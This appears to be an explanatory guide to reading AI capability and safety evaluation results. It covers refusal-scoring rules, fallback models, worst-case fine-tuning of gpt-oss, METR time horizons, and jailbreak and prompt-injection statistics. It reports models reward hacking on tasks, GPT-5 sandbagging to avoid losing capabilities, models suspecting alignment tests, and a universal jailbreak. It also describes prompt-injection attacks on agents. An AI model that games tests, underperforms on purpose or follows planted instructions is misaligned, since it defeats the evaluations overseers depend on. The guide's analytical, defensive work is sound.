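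The choice of rule changes the score by about 7 points, while the two runs differ by only about 2.4 points under the same rule. The remaining gap is hard to interpret because SecureBio tested a pre-release checkpoint, its settings may have differed from OpenAI's, and some of the gap may be chance.

Excluding refusals from a score assumes that the refused questions are about as hard as the rest, but they often aren't a random sample. LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 nearly always refused tasks about pathogen biology and never refused those about model organisms such as zebrafish. On one drug-development benchmark, the model answered only 7 of 100 tasks. A score based on those 7 could be either too high or too low for the other 93.

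### When a weaker model answers

The fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 described earlier also complicated outside tests of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Testers who used Anthropic's API could either turn on the fallback or receive a refusal. In Claude Code the switch happened automatically and, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains, appeared only in a log entry separate from the answer. A careless tester could credit Fable 5 with work that Opus 4.8 had done.

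Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives results with the fallback on because the model refused so many questions related to biology and cybersecurity. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 and its fallback together scored 93.18%. With every refusal counted as a failure, the score was 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from 2nd place to 94th.

The difference of 37.62 points consists of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right. Fable 5 therefore refused at least 37.62% of the questions and answered at most 62.38%. It got 55.56% of all the questions right, so its accuracy on those it answered was at least 89%. Its 94th place results from the filters and doesn't suggest that the model is weak at science.

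For a customer, 93.18% is a reasonable typical value, since the customer gets the fallback too. It is less useful for judging what an attacker could do after getting past the filters. The weaker fallback model supplied answers in precisely the dangerous subjects, so the combined score probably understates the underlying model's ability there. The 55.56% figure is a safe but very loose lower bound for the underlying model on the same questions.

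The results for the successor allow a tighter calculation. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the model scored 85.02% on a test of command-line work with fallback models helping on 23 of the 267 tasks, and 79.03% with those 23 counted as failures. These scores correspond to 227 and 211 solved tasks, so the fallback runs solved 16 of the 23. Without filters or fallback, Fable 5.1 would have solved between 211 and 234 tasks in that run, or between 79.0% and 87.6%. When fallback is this rare, the choice of scoring rule doesn't change the score much.

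Testers don't always measure fallback in the same unit. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, gave Fable 5 an overall score of 64.9 and reported fallback to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks. For Fable 5.1, it reported that fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens. These figures don't establish that fallback halved, because a refused task may use far more or far fewer tokens than an average one.

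### Helpful-only models and worst-case training

Developers can avoid the problem of scoring refusals by testing a helpful-only model, a version they trained to comply with requests it would normally refuse. OpenAI did this when it tested whether Astra had reached the Critical level in biology, which concerns helping experts design new threats.

A version of a model trained not to refuse doesn't always score higher than the ordinary one. In OpenAI's tests, one such version scored 0.45 against the ordinary model's 0.42 at predicting which bat coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, but 0.35 against 0.40 at predicting how mutations affect a human protein. Both versions were well below OpenAI's thresholds of 0.75 and 0.60. Removing refusals adds no knowledge, and the extra training might reduce the model's skill, so it makes sense to test both versions and take the higher score, as OpenAI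 did for the protein test. That score is still a lower bound on what the model could achieve with further training.

OpenAI tried to get closer to an upper bound in 2025, before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that anyone can download and retrain. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) set out to do what a capable attacker would do with the larger model. They assumed the attacker had technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

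The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. For biology, they also trained it on expert material and taught it to use a web browser better. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges.

In biology, the training made a large difference on some tests. The released model scored 0% on a set of long-form questions about making biological weapons because it refused them all, while the retrained model beat the expert baseline of roughly 20%. But the retrained model outscored OpenAI's o3 on only one of the four in-house biology tests, by one point. In cybersecurity, the gains were small. The retrained model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but within the margin of error, and it completed none of five cyber ranges without hints.

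Wallace and colleagues then tried several other ways to raise the hacking scores, and none added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker working offline might manage that many, but on a live system so many attempts would probably be detected. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model had not reached the High level in either field, and OpenAI released the models.

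This is much better evidence of an upper bound than a low score on the released model would have been. Several methods failed to add more than a few points to the hacking scores, which suggests that the scores were near the limit for a model and attacker of that kind. But the bound isn't strict. Wallace and colleagues list reasons the true worst case may be higher than their result, including small training sets, simple tools, and no attempt to restore the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

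In biology, the argument also relies on OpenAI's earlier, unexplained decision to place o3 below the High level. The retrained model looked safe largely because it was no better overall than o3. If that decision was wrong, the comparison offers little reassurance.

Another claim in the study, that gpt-oss added little risk, has the opposite bias. Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss but not the rival open-weight models they compared it with, and found it only slightly more dangerous in biology, if at all. The rivals would probably have scored higher with the same retraining, so the comparison exaggerates the risk gpt-oss added. That makes the claim more convincing, although a series of such releases could still add up to a large risk.

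### Prior exposure to the material

Contamination pushes capability scores the other way. The clearest case in the Astra card is the 100% on ExploitBench, which OpenAI says contamination may have inflated. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the score among the model's achievements, and Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* calls it "a perfect 100%". Readers who see the number in either article can find the caveat in the card.

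ExploitBench gives the model 41 known flaws, along with the fix for each. The model gets five attempts per flaw and earns full marks if any one of them runs the attacker's code. Astra's 100% is therefore a best-of-five result on flaws that were already public. Both features make the score too high as an estimate of how often Astra would succeed in one attempt at an unfamiliar flaw, and a score of 100% cannot be an underestimate.

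Even so, Astra's skill goes beyond memory. On OpenAI's version of the test with only recent flaws, Astra ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate trial, OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser without offering any ideas. It succeeded after 29 hours against a version that turned out to lack some protections, and after another 12 hours against the official release.

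These successes are much cleaner evidence than the 100%, because a model can't have memorized a flaw that nobody had found. They show that Astra can sometimes break well-defended software, but not how often it would succeed, because OpenAI's experts chose only a few targets. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), and none of those 86 was against a fully hardened target. Those failures are a good reason not to take 100% as Astra's success rate against real systems, though they don't invalidate OpenAI's successes.

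Testers can do a lot to prevent contamination. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote up procedures they had used themselves that weren't available online. Wallace and colleagues let their model browse the web during hacking challenges but blocked sites that published solutions. Tests can also contain clues to their own answers. In one biology test, the model had to find which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some early checkpoints of OpenAI's models worked out that only one would, because a label in the test software contained "single_true". A careful tester also reads a sample of the successful runs to look for other shortcuts like this, which are forms of reward hacking.

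### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also get a low score because it is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, tested GPT-5.5 for this by letting it learn that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model showed almost no sign of underperformance, answering every question correctly on two versions of a question set and scoring 99.6% on another task.

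OpenAI reports that in 52% of the samples where GPT-5.5 had a motive to sandbag, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% in matching samples without the motive. The model may have had no inclination to sandbag, or it may have answered honestly because it suspected a test. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found in 2025 that the earlier GPT-5 did sometimes sandbag to avoid losing capabilities.

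Developers may also miss covert sandbagging, even when they look for it. Low scores, such as Astra's results on the tests for the Critical level in biology, are therefore reassuring only if the model was trying.

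## Reading estimates of how long a task a model can complete

A time horizon is a capability score measured in hours of human work, so anything that distorts capability scores can distort it. The best-known estimates come from METR, whose *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method after finding that the time a human expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. Hours are easier to picture than a benchmark percentage, but people can easily mistake them for how long the model itself can work.

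### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful human attempts. If one person takes 2 hours and another takes 8, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8), or 4 hours, whereas the ordinary average is 5. METR uses estimates for tasks without reliable human times.

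The model then attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for reward hacking, correct the scores and check that the model had enough tokens. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to predict the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the time a human takes to complete the task. The logarithm helps because the longest tasks take roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest.

The curve has this formula:

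P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and β (beta) sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%. The chance is 80% when (t/h)^β equals 1/4, which gives:

80% horizon = h ÷ 4^(1/β)

METR originally estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for a 50% success rate and 25 minutes for 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts (tdo, 2025). The 80% horizon is about 5.5 times shorter, which corresponds to a β of about 0.81. On the same curve, GPT-5 would succeed at 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is more relevant to someone who needs dependable work. An attacker who can keep trying may accept a 26% chance of success, so even the 50% horizon can understate the length of task that matters for misuse.

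The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average success rate across tasks of that length, and a model's success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The 80% and 50% horizons are also less independent than they look. In a January 2026 note on the method's limitations, METR explains that the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the easy and hard ends separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve may flatten, which can lower the 80% horizon even though the model got no worse at anything.

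### Claude Mythos Preview and the limit of the tasks

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the model's 50% horizon as at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite were 16 hours or longer.

Five tasks are too few to find the length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%. If a model solves three of the five, its measured success rate is 60%, but the 95% interval for tasks of that length runs from about 15% to 95%, so the 50% point could be well under 16 hours or far above it. A stronger model might solve every task in the suite, in which case the curve would never drop to 50% and the horizon would have no finite value. METR calls measurements in this range "unstable and less meaningful" and doesn't give precise estimates above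 16 hours, so "at least" reflects the suite's lack of longer tasks.

The interval starts at 8.5 hours, which is a safer lower bound than 16 hours on how well the model handles tasks of this kind, though 16 hours is not a strict bound in any case. Even the lower figure depends on METR having the task lengths right, and many of the lengths given for long tasks are guesses. METR (2026) reports that it timed humans on only five of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

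A model's true horizon could also be above the top of the interval. METR calculates the interval by repeatedly drawing random samples from its own tasks and runs and refitting the curve. This shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks were in the suite, but it can't show the effect of adding a 100-hour task or using a better harness. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is higher than Mythos Preview's, even though Opus 4.6 has the lower estimate, so treating the tops as ceilings would wrongly suggest that Opus 4.6 has the higher limit.

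Suppose a developer has promised stronger security for any model whose 50% horizon exceeds a set limit. If the limit is 8 hours, Mythos Preview has probably exceeded it, since even the bottom of the interval is higher. If the limit is 16 hours, the model may well have exceeded it, but the evidence isn't conclusive. If the limit is 40 hours, the test can't show whether the model has exceeded it, so the developer should act as though it might have.

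When a model nears the limit of what a task suite can measure, the raw results can be more useful than the fitted horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, says that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. These counts don't depend on the shape of a fitted curve, but they do depend on the estimated task lengths, and the figure of 14 reflects the model's best attempt at each task.

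### Longer tasks and the latest estimates

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated in early 2026. On November 20, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using additional tasks that should take humans far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, reports that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete work that would take a person about one working week.

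Mythos Preview's 16 hours was a minimum, and the tasks have since changed, so dividing a 40-hour week by 16 hours does not show that horizons grew 2.5-fold between the two tests. When METR last revised its suite, in January 2026, its estimate for the same GPT-5 model rose 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Comparisons between models are much safer when both were tested on the same version of the suite.

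The models did worse on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. A horizon of a week therefore applies to tasks with checkable answers and gives little indication of how well a model would choose a research direction.

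Using longer tasks may not keep the time horizon a useful measure indefinitely. METR counts a task as long only if it doesn't split easily into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour math problems are still one-hour tasks. Cotra points out that most software projects lasting months do split into pieces, which is how teams manage them. If AI systems can divide up the work and keep good records, a model with an 80-hour horizon might make steady progress on a project of almost any size, and its horizon would understate what it could do. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself be a two-month task.

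### Two estimates for GPT-5.4

In April 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.4's 50% horizon at about 13 hours if successes obtained by reward hacking count, and about 6 hours if they count as failures. METR usually rescores such runs as failures, so the 6-hour figure is the one comparable to its estimates for other models.

The gap in hours makes the difference in success rates look larger than it is. If GPT-5.4's curve had the same slope as GPT-5's, a 6-hour horizon would mean a 44% success rate on 8-hour tasks, and a 13-hour horizon would mean 60%. The curve is so flat that a change of 16 percentage points more than doubles the horizon. This is also one reason the confidence intervals are wide.

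The 6-hour estimate is a reasonable lower bound on how long a task GPT-5.4 can complete without cheating. When a model cheats on a task, METR can't tell from that run whether it could have done the task properly. Counting the run as a failure may therefore understate the model's skill, just as scoring a refusal as a wrong answer may.

The 13-hour estimate assumes that GPT-5.4 could have honestly completed every task it cheated on. It is therefore an upper bound for these runs, though better elicitation could raise it. The estimate also helps predict GPT-5.4's score on tests where nobody checks for cheating, and compare it with a rival whose tester didn't check either. With cheating allowed, GPT-5.4 appears slightly ahead of Opus 4.6's 12 hours. Under METR's usual rule, its horizon is about half that of Opus 4.6, but the intervals are so wide that the order of the two models is still uncertain.

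The gap between the two numbers may matter more than either number to someone deciding whether to give the model real work. It shows that GPT-5.4 cheated often enough to change the result substantially, at least in an environment where cheating could earn a pass. A company that accepts the model's code whenever it passes automatic tests could have the same problem.

### Horizons as a guide to real work

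METR's tasks differ from ordinary work in several ways, and some of the differences have opposite effects.

| Feature of the test | Why it matters | Horizon as an estimate for real work |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy tasks with automatic scoring | Real work often has unclear goals and involves other people | Too high |
| Human testers who are new to the project | They take longer than regular staff, so the task counts as longer | Too high |
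| Failed human attempts left out | Hard tasks can count as shorter than they are | Too low |
| A standard harness | A product designed for the model may get more out of it | Too low, if there is an effect |
| A narrow range of fields | Models are much better at some kinds of work than others | Depends on the field |

The first two are probably the most important for an employer. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did. Developers also train models heavily on problems that a program can grade, so benchmarks made of such problems tend to favor the models. As for the human testers, METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. If a task takes a newcomer 16 hours but takes someone who knows the code 4, a model that completes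 it saves the regular employee only 4 hours.

Including people's failed attempts, by contrast, raises the estimated time horizons. METR leaves these attempts out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but someone who gives up after ten hours has still provided some evidence that the task takes longer than that. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with failed attempts included and found that they rose by 28% to 47%.

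The choice of harness has had a smaller and less consistent effect. When METR moved its original tasks to a new testing system, o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. METR also tried Claude Code and Codex and found no significant improvement over its own harness. This is reassuring for the models METR tried, but a later model could depend more on its tools.

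Differences between fields can affect the estimate more than anything else in the table. The January note reports similar horizons for math and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. A model with a 16-hour horizon for software would have a horizon of only 10 to 24 minutes on those tasks. The method may not work at all for some collections of tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, even though expensive jobs should usually take longer.

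#### Evidence from inside companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how well agents do the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without help. That suggests a 50% horizon of around two or three hours for this work, far below a week. Success varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

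Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that extrapolations of METR's chart are badly misleading. For the same models at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam also puts the extrapolated horizon for the best models on September 1 at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which would be only about 12 and 9 minutes.

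Naam is probably right that the benchmark overstates what models can do in everyday research, but the size of the gap is doubtful. Naam derived the long horizons in the comparison from a general index of AI capability; METR didn't measure them. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to bad tasks. If a fifth of the jobs that employees give a model are impossible as described, no model can succeed on more than 80% of them at any length, and a few more impossible jobs would put the horizon at zero. Employees assign such jobs without knowing it, whereas benchmark designers try to remove them.

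Another test points the same way. Epoch AI, a research organization, gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

These results don't justify reducing every horizon by the same factor when the concern is misuse. Some dangerous tasks, such as writing an exploit, are tidy in METR's sense because the attacker can check whether the result works. Cotra thinks that on extremely well-specified software tasks, such as writing a compiler, models already had horizons of more than 100 hours in March 2026, far above their measured ones. METR's estimate may be too low for such tasks and too high for messier operations that require staying hidden in a live network or persuading people.

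### Common misreadings

A model with a 16-hour horizon has an estimated 50% chance of completing a task that would take a human 16 hours. The most common mistake is to read this as meaning that the model can work reliably by itself for 16 hours. A 50% success rate isn't reliable, and models are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. Poleg, in *The Task Horizon*, correctly labels a chart of METR's estimates as showing 50% success, then describes it as showing the length of work that AI can "complete reliably".

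A 16-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a company can hand over all its tasks shorter than 16 hours. METR notes that some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are damaging or hard to spot. Nobody can currently measure a 99% horizon. METR estimates that doing so would take around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

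Some people go further and read the chart as a forecast for jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes widely shared posts suggesting that models may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR replies that even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs, since most jobs involve other people, knowledge built up over time and results that a program can't score. The January note adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double automation. A model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure may take a person longer to fix.

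Readers can also make too much of small differences between models. In the same note, METR gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and one of the method's main authors says they have no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the individual estimates, because the models are tested on the same tasks and tend to do badly on the same ones. Even so, METR says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

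The same proportional increase in time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results from 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Rapid growth in the lower range may be due more to the tasks than to improvements in the models.

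The long-run trend is more dependable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler found that a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one tester and another, would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. A reported 16 hours could then be anywhere from 7 to 37. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount leaves their growth rate unchanged. An error that affects long tasks more than short ones could make the doubling time wrong too. This could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best testers, for instance, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

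## Reading jailbreak and prompt-injection results

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to help with something it should refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that makes an AI agent depart from what its user or developer asked for, usually one that an attacker has planted in a web page, email or file the agent reads. The user is normally the attacker in a jailbreak and the victim in a planted, or indirect, injection.

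Jailbreak and prompt-injection results depend on the attacker as much as on the model, since a weak attacker makes any model look safe. The answers to four questions largely indicate whether a result is closer to the best case or the worst case.

| Question | Makes the danger look smaller | Makes the danger look larger |
|---|---|---|
| Are the attacks fixed, or can the attacker adapt? | A fixed set of attacks that developers already know about | Attacks chosen because they beat the model in question |
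| How many attempts does the attacker get? | Fewer than a real attacker would make | More than a real attacker could make |
| What counts as success? | An average over attempts, if the attacker needs only one success | Any success in many attempts, if the attacker gets one chance or needs many successes |
| What did the testers attack? | The whole product, if the attacker might steal the model or switch off its filters | The model alone, if the reader cares about the product |

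### Fixed and adaptive attackers

For its fixed test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had attacker models write prompts that would jailbreak earlier GPT models, then measured how often each model refused to give unsafe help. On high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the time and Astra 97.3%. On cybersecurity prompts, Sol refused 59.0% of the time and Astra 91.5%.

The same prompts distort the two results in opposite directions. They were written to attack earlier models, so Sol's low scores overstate how often a typical attack would succeed. Those attacks are old for Astra, so its 2.7% failure rate in biology probably understates how often an attack tailored to it could succeed. The gap between the models therefore exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI repeats the cybersecurity comparison in a post about Astra's safeguards, and a reader who mistook the 59% for Sol's refusal rate in ordinary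 use would probably underestimate Sol considerably.

Training on the same attacks can't fully explain Astra's score, because half the prompts in each category came from the held-out attacker mentioned earlier. Even if all of Astra's biology failures were in that half, it would have failed on only 5.4% of those prompts. For cybersecurity, the maximum is 17%.

Fixed tests can greatly underestimate how often attackers succeed when they adapt to a defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When they adapted their attacks to each defense, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defense let through 2% of attacks on a fixed benchmark but 96% of the adapted ones. A filter that did better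 than most still let through 71%.

Results against adaptive automated attackers also don't show the worst case, because people can do better. On a subset of the scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 participants in a competition collectively succeeded every time. A good result against an adaptive program, such as Astra's in OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test, is therefore still a best-case reading if the concern is skilled human attackers.

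The rates Nasr and colleagues report are closer to a worst case. They picked the attack they thought most likely to beat each defense, assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power, and in some tests gave the attacker a filter's confidence scores, which a real attacker may not see. Their results show that the original near-zero rates were unreliable, but not that 90% of real attacks would succeed.

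### What 8.5% over 15 attempts means

Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 curated prompt injections against agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. OpenAI reports an attack success rate of 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts per scenario succeeds, averaged across the harmful actions the attackers wanted.

The arithmetic is the same as for pass@4. If every scenario is equally vulnerable, the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

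1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts are independent and each has the same probability p of success, an 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts implies a p of about 0.6%. With 150 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to about 59%. But the 8.5% could also come from a few scenarios in which the attack always works and many in which it never does, in which case more attempts make no difference.

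| Attempts | All scenarios equally vulnerable | Attacks always work in 8.5% of scenarios and never in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 8.5% |
| 15 | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| 150 | 59% | 8.5% |

The 8.5% alone can't show which assumption is closer to the truth. The rates for 1 and 10 attempts, also marked on OpenAI's chart, help because the first assumption predicts just under 6% for 10 attempts and the second predicts 8.5%. But an attack that fails 15 times in a scenario might still succeed on the hundredth attempt, so a curve that stops at 15 attempts can't establish the rate at 150.

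If the attempts are independent within each scenario and the attacker doesn't improve, the attack success rate after 150 attempts must be between 8.5% and 59%, whatever the mix of scenarios. An attacker who learns from each failure could exceed 59%. Gray Swan's attacks came from a curated set, so the test provides little evidence about such an attacker.

Astra's advantage over Sol also depends on the number of attempts. Sol's rate is about 3.2 times Astra's at 15 attempts. If all scenarios were equally vulnerable, Sol's rate at 150 attempts would be about 96%, only 1.6 times Astra's.

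According to Superalign, Anthropic found that prompt injections against an agent running an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200, both without extra safeguards. The second rate would have been close to 100% if all scenarios had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, but still 17.8% if attacks had always worked in some scenarios and never in others. The single-attempt rate isn't enough to predict the rate over many attempts, so testers need to allow about as many attempts as the attacker they have in mind would make.

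Prompt-injection success also depends on the setting, so a single rate for a model can hide large differences. In the same tests, no attack succeeded against an Opus 4.6 agent restricted to coding in a terminal, even with 200 attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar split for GPT-5.6, which resisted direct injections well but failed more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content.

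#### Averages and worst cases

OpenAI also reports that Astra resisted indirect injections 99.79% of the time in an internal test, up from 96.23%. This is an average over individual queries, so about 0.21% of them led to a failure. If every query carried the same independent risk, an attacker would have a 3% chance of at least one success in 15 queries and an 88% chance in 1,000.

The 99.79% and 8.5% figures don't contradict each other and can't be compared directly, because the attacks and counting rules differ. OpenAI's test may also favor Astra, because it relies on GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training. An average is useful for estimating how many attacks in a large batch will succeed, but it is a poor guide to whether one persistent attacker eventually will.

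OpenAI's worst-case measure for multi-turn jailbreaks counts a single unsafe answer as a failure and plots how the share of cases in which the model stays safe changes with the number of attempts. The true share can only fall as attempts increase. The curve is more useful than a single percentage because readers can choose the point that matches the attacker they are worried about.

### Comparing rates from different studies

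In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often compare attack success rates that measure different things. A comparison is fair only if the two rates estimate comparable quantities and each test measures its quantity accurately.

One study reported success rates of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival on the same model. The rival got one response per request, while the new method generated 392 and kept the most promising. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time. The new method may still have been better, but we can't tell from these numbers.

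Chouldechova and colleagues then sent harmful requests to a similar model 50 times each, without any jailbreak, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model, also counting a request as successful if any of about 50 attempts worked. The studies used different judges of success, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but repetition may account for most of the 88%. That result is still good evidence that the model can produce harmful responses when requests are repeated, but it is weak evidence that the jailbreak itself is powerful.

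The choice of prompts can also inflate the success rate. Some of the supposedly harmful prompts in the earlier study asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten prompts about political activities clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy forbade, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. If a model answered all ten, the success rate on this part of the test would be 100%, even though the model had done little wrong.

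Mistakes by the judge, which is often another AI model, can distort a comparison even when the prompts are good. The expected rate is:

reported rate = (true rate × share of real successes the judge catches) + ((1 − true rate) × share of safe answers it wrongly flags)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The reported failure rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge raises more false alarms on one system and misses more real failures on the other. They recommend publishing the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each type of attack.

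False alarms distort results most when one successful attack is enough to count as a failure. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers at random. A model that never gave an unsafe answer would still have a 14% chance of appearing to fail at least once in 15 attempts. When an any-success rate is low, it is therefore worth checking whether people reviewed the apparent successes, as Nasr and colleagues did.

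Comparisons within one test are much safer. The drop from 27.0% to 8.5% is good evidence that Astra resists Gray Swan's attacks better than Sol does. Comparing the 8.5% with another company's figure from a different set of attacks would show very little.

### The model alone or the whole product

OpenAI ran both its fixed and its multi-turn jailbreak tests on Astra without the filters that protect the product. For the same attacks, the product should fail no more often than the model alone, because a filter can block an unsafe answer but can't turn a refusal into one.

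Filters help less when they fail on the same attacks as the model. In an invented example, a model stops 95% of attacks, and a filter stops 90% of unsafe answers when tested on its own. If their failures are unrelated, 0.5% of attacks get through both. If every attack that gets past the model also gets past the filter, 5% get through. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its filters to make shared failures less likely. For the Opus 4.6 agent on a graphical interface, safeguards cut the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, so most of the attacks that succeeded without safeguards still worked with them.

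Astra's 2.7% failure rate on the fixed biology prompts overstates how often the product would fail on those prompts, because the test was run with the filters off. The rate could be too high or too low as an estimate of how often a determined attacker would beat the product, because the attacks tested were also old.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that companies should report results both with and without safeguards. Results without safeguards show what could happen if someone bypasses them or steals the model, and results with safeguards show whether they work. In their tests, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o had similar knowledge of dangerous chemistry, scoring 70% to 75%, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Readers need both the knowledge scores and the compliance rates to see that o1 complied less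 often and how much damage it could do if its safeguards failed.

### Why one universal jailbreak outweighs a high average

A universal jailbreak is a single attack that works on many forbidden requests without redesign. In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports that AISI's expert testers found one that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had given them, including in long agentic tasks. The testers took six hours to develop it.

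An average can make a universal jailbreak nearly invisible. Suppose a model blocks 9,990 of 10,000 attacks, for a score of 99.9%. If one of the ten that got through is universal, it lowers the score by only 0.01 percentage points, but attackers will choose it and share it, and anyone who learns it can succeed on almost any later request.

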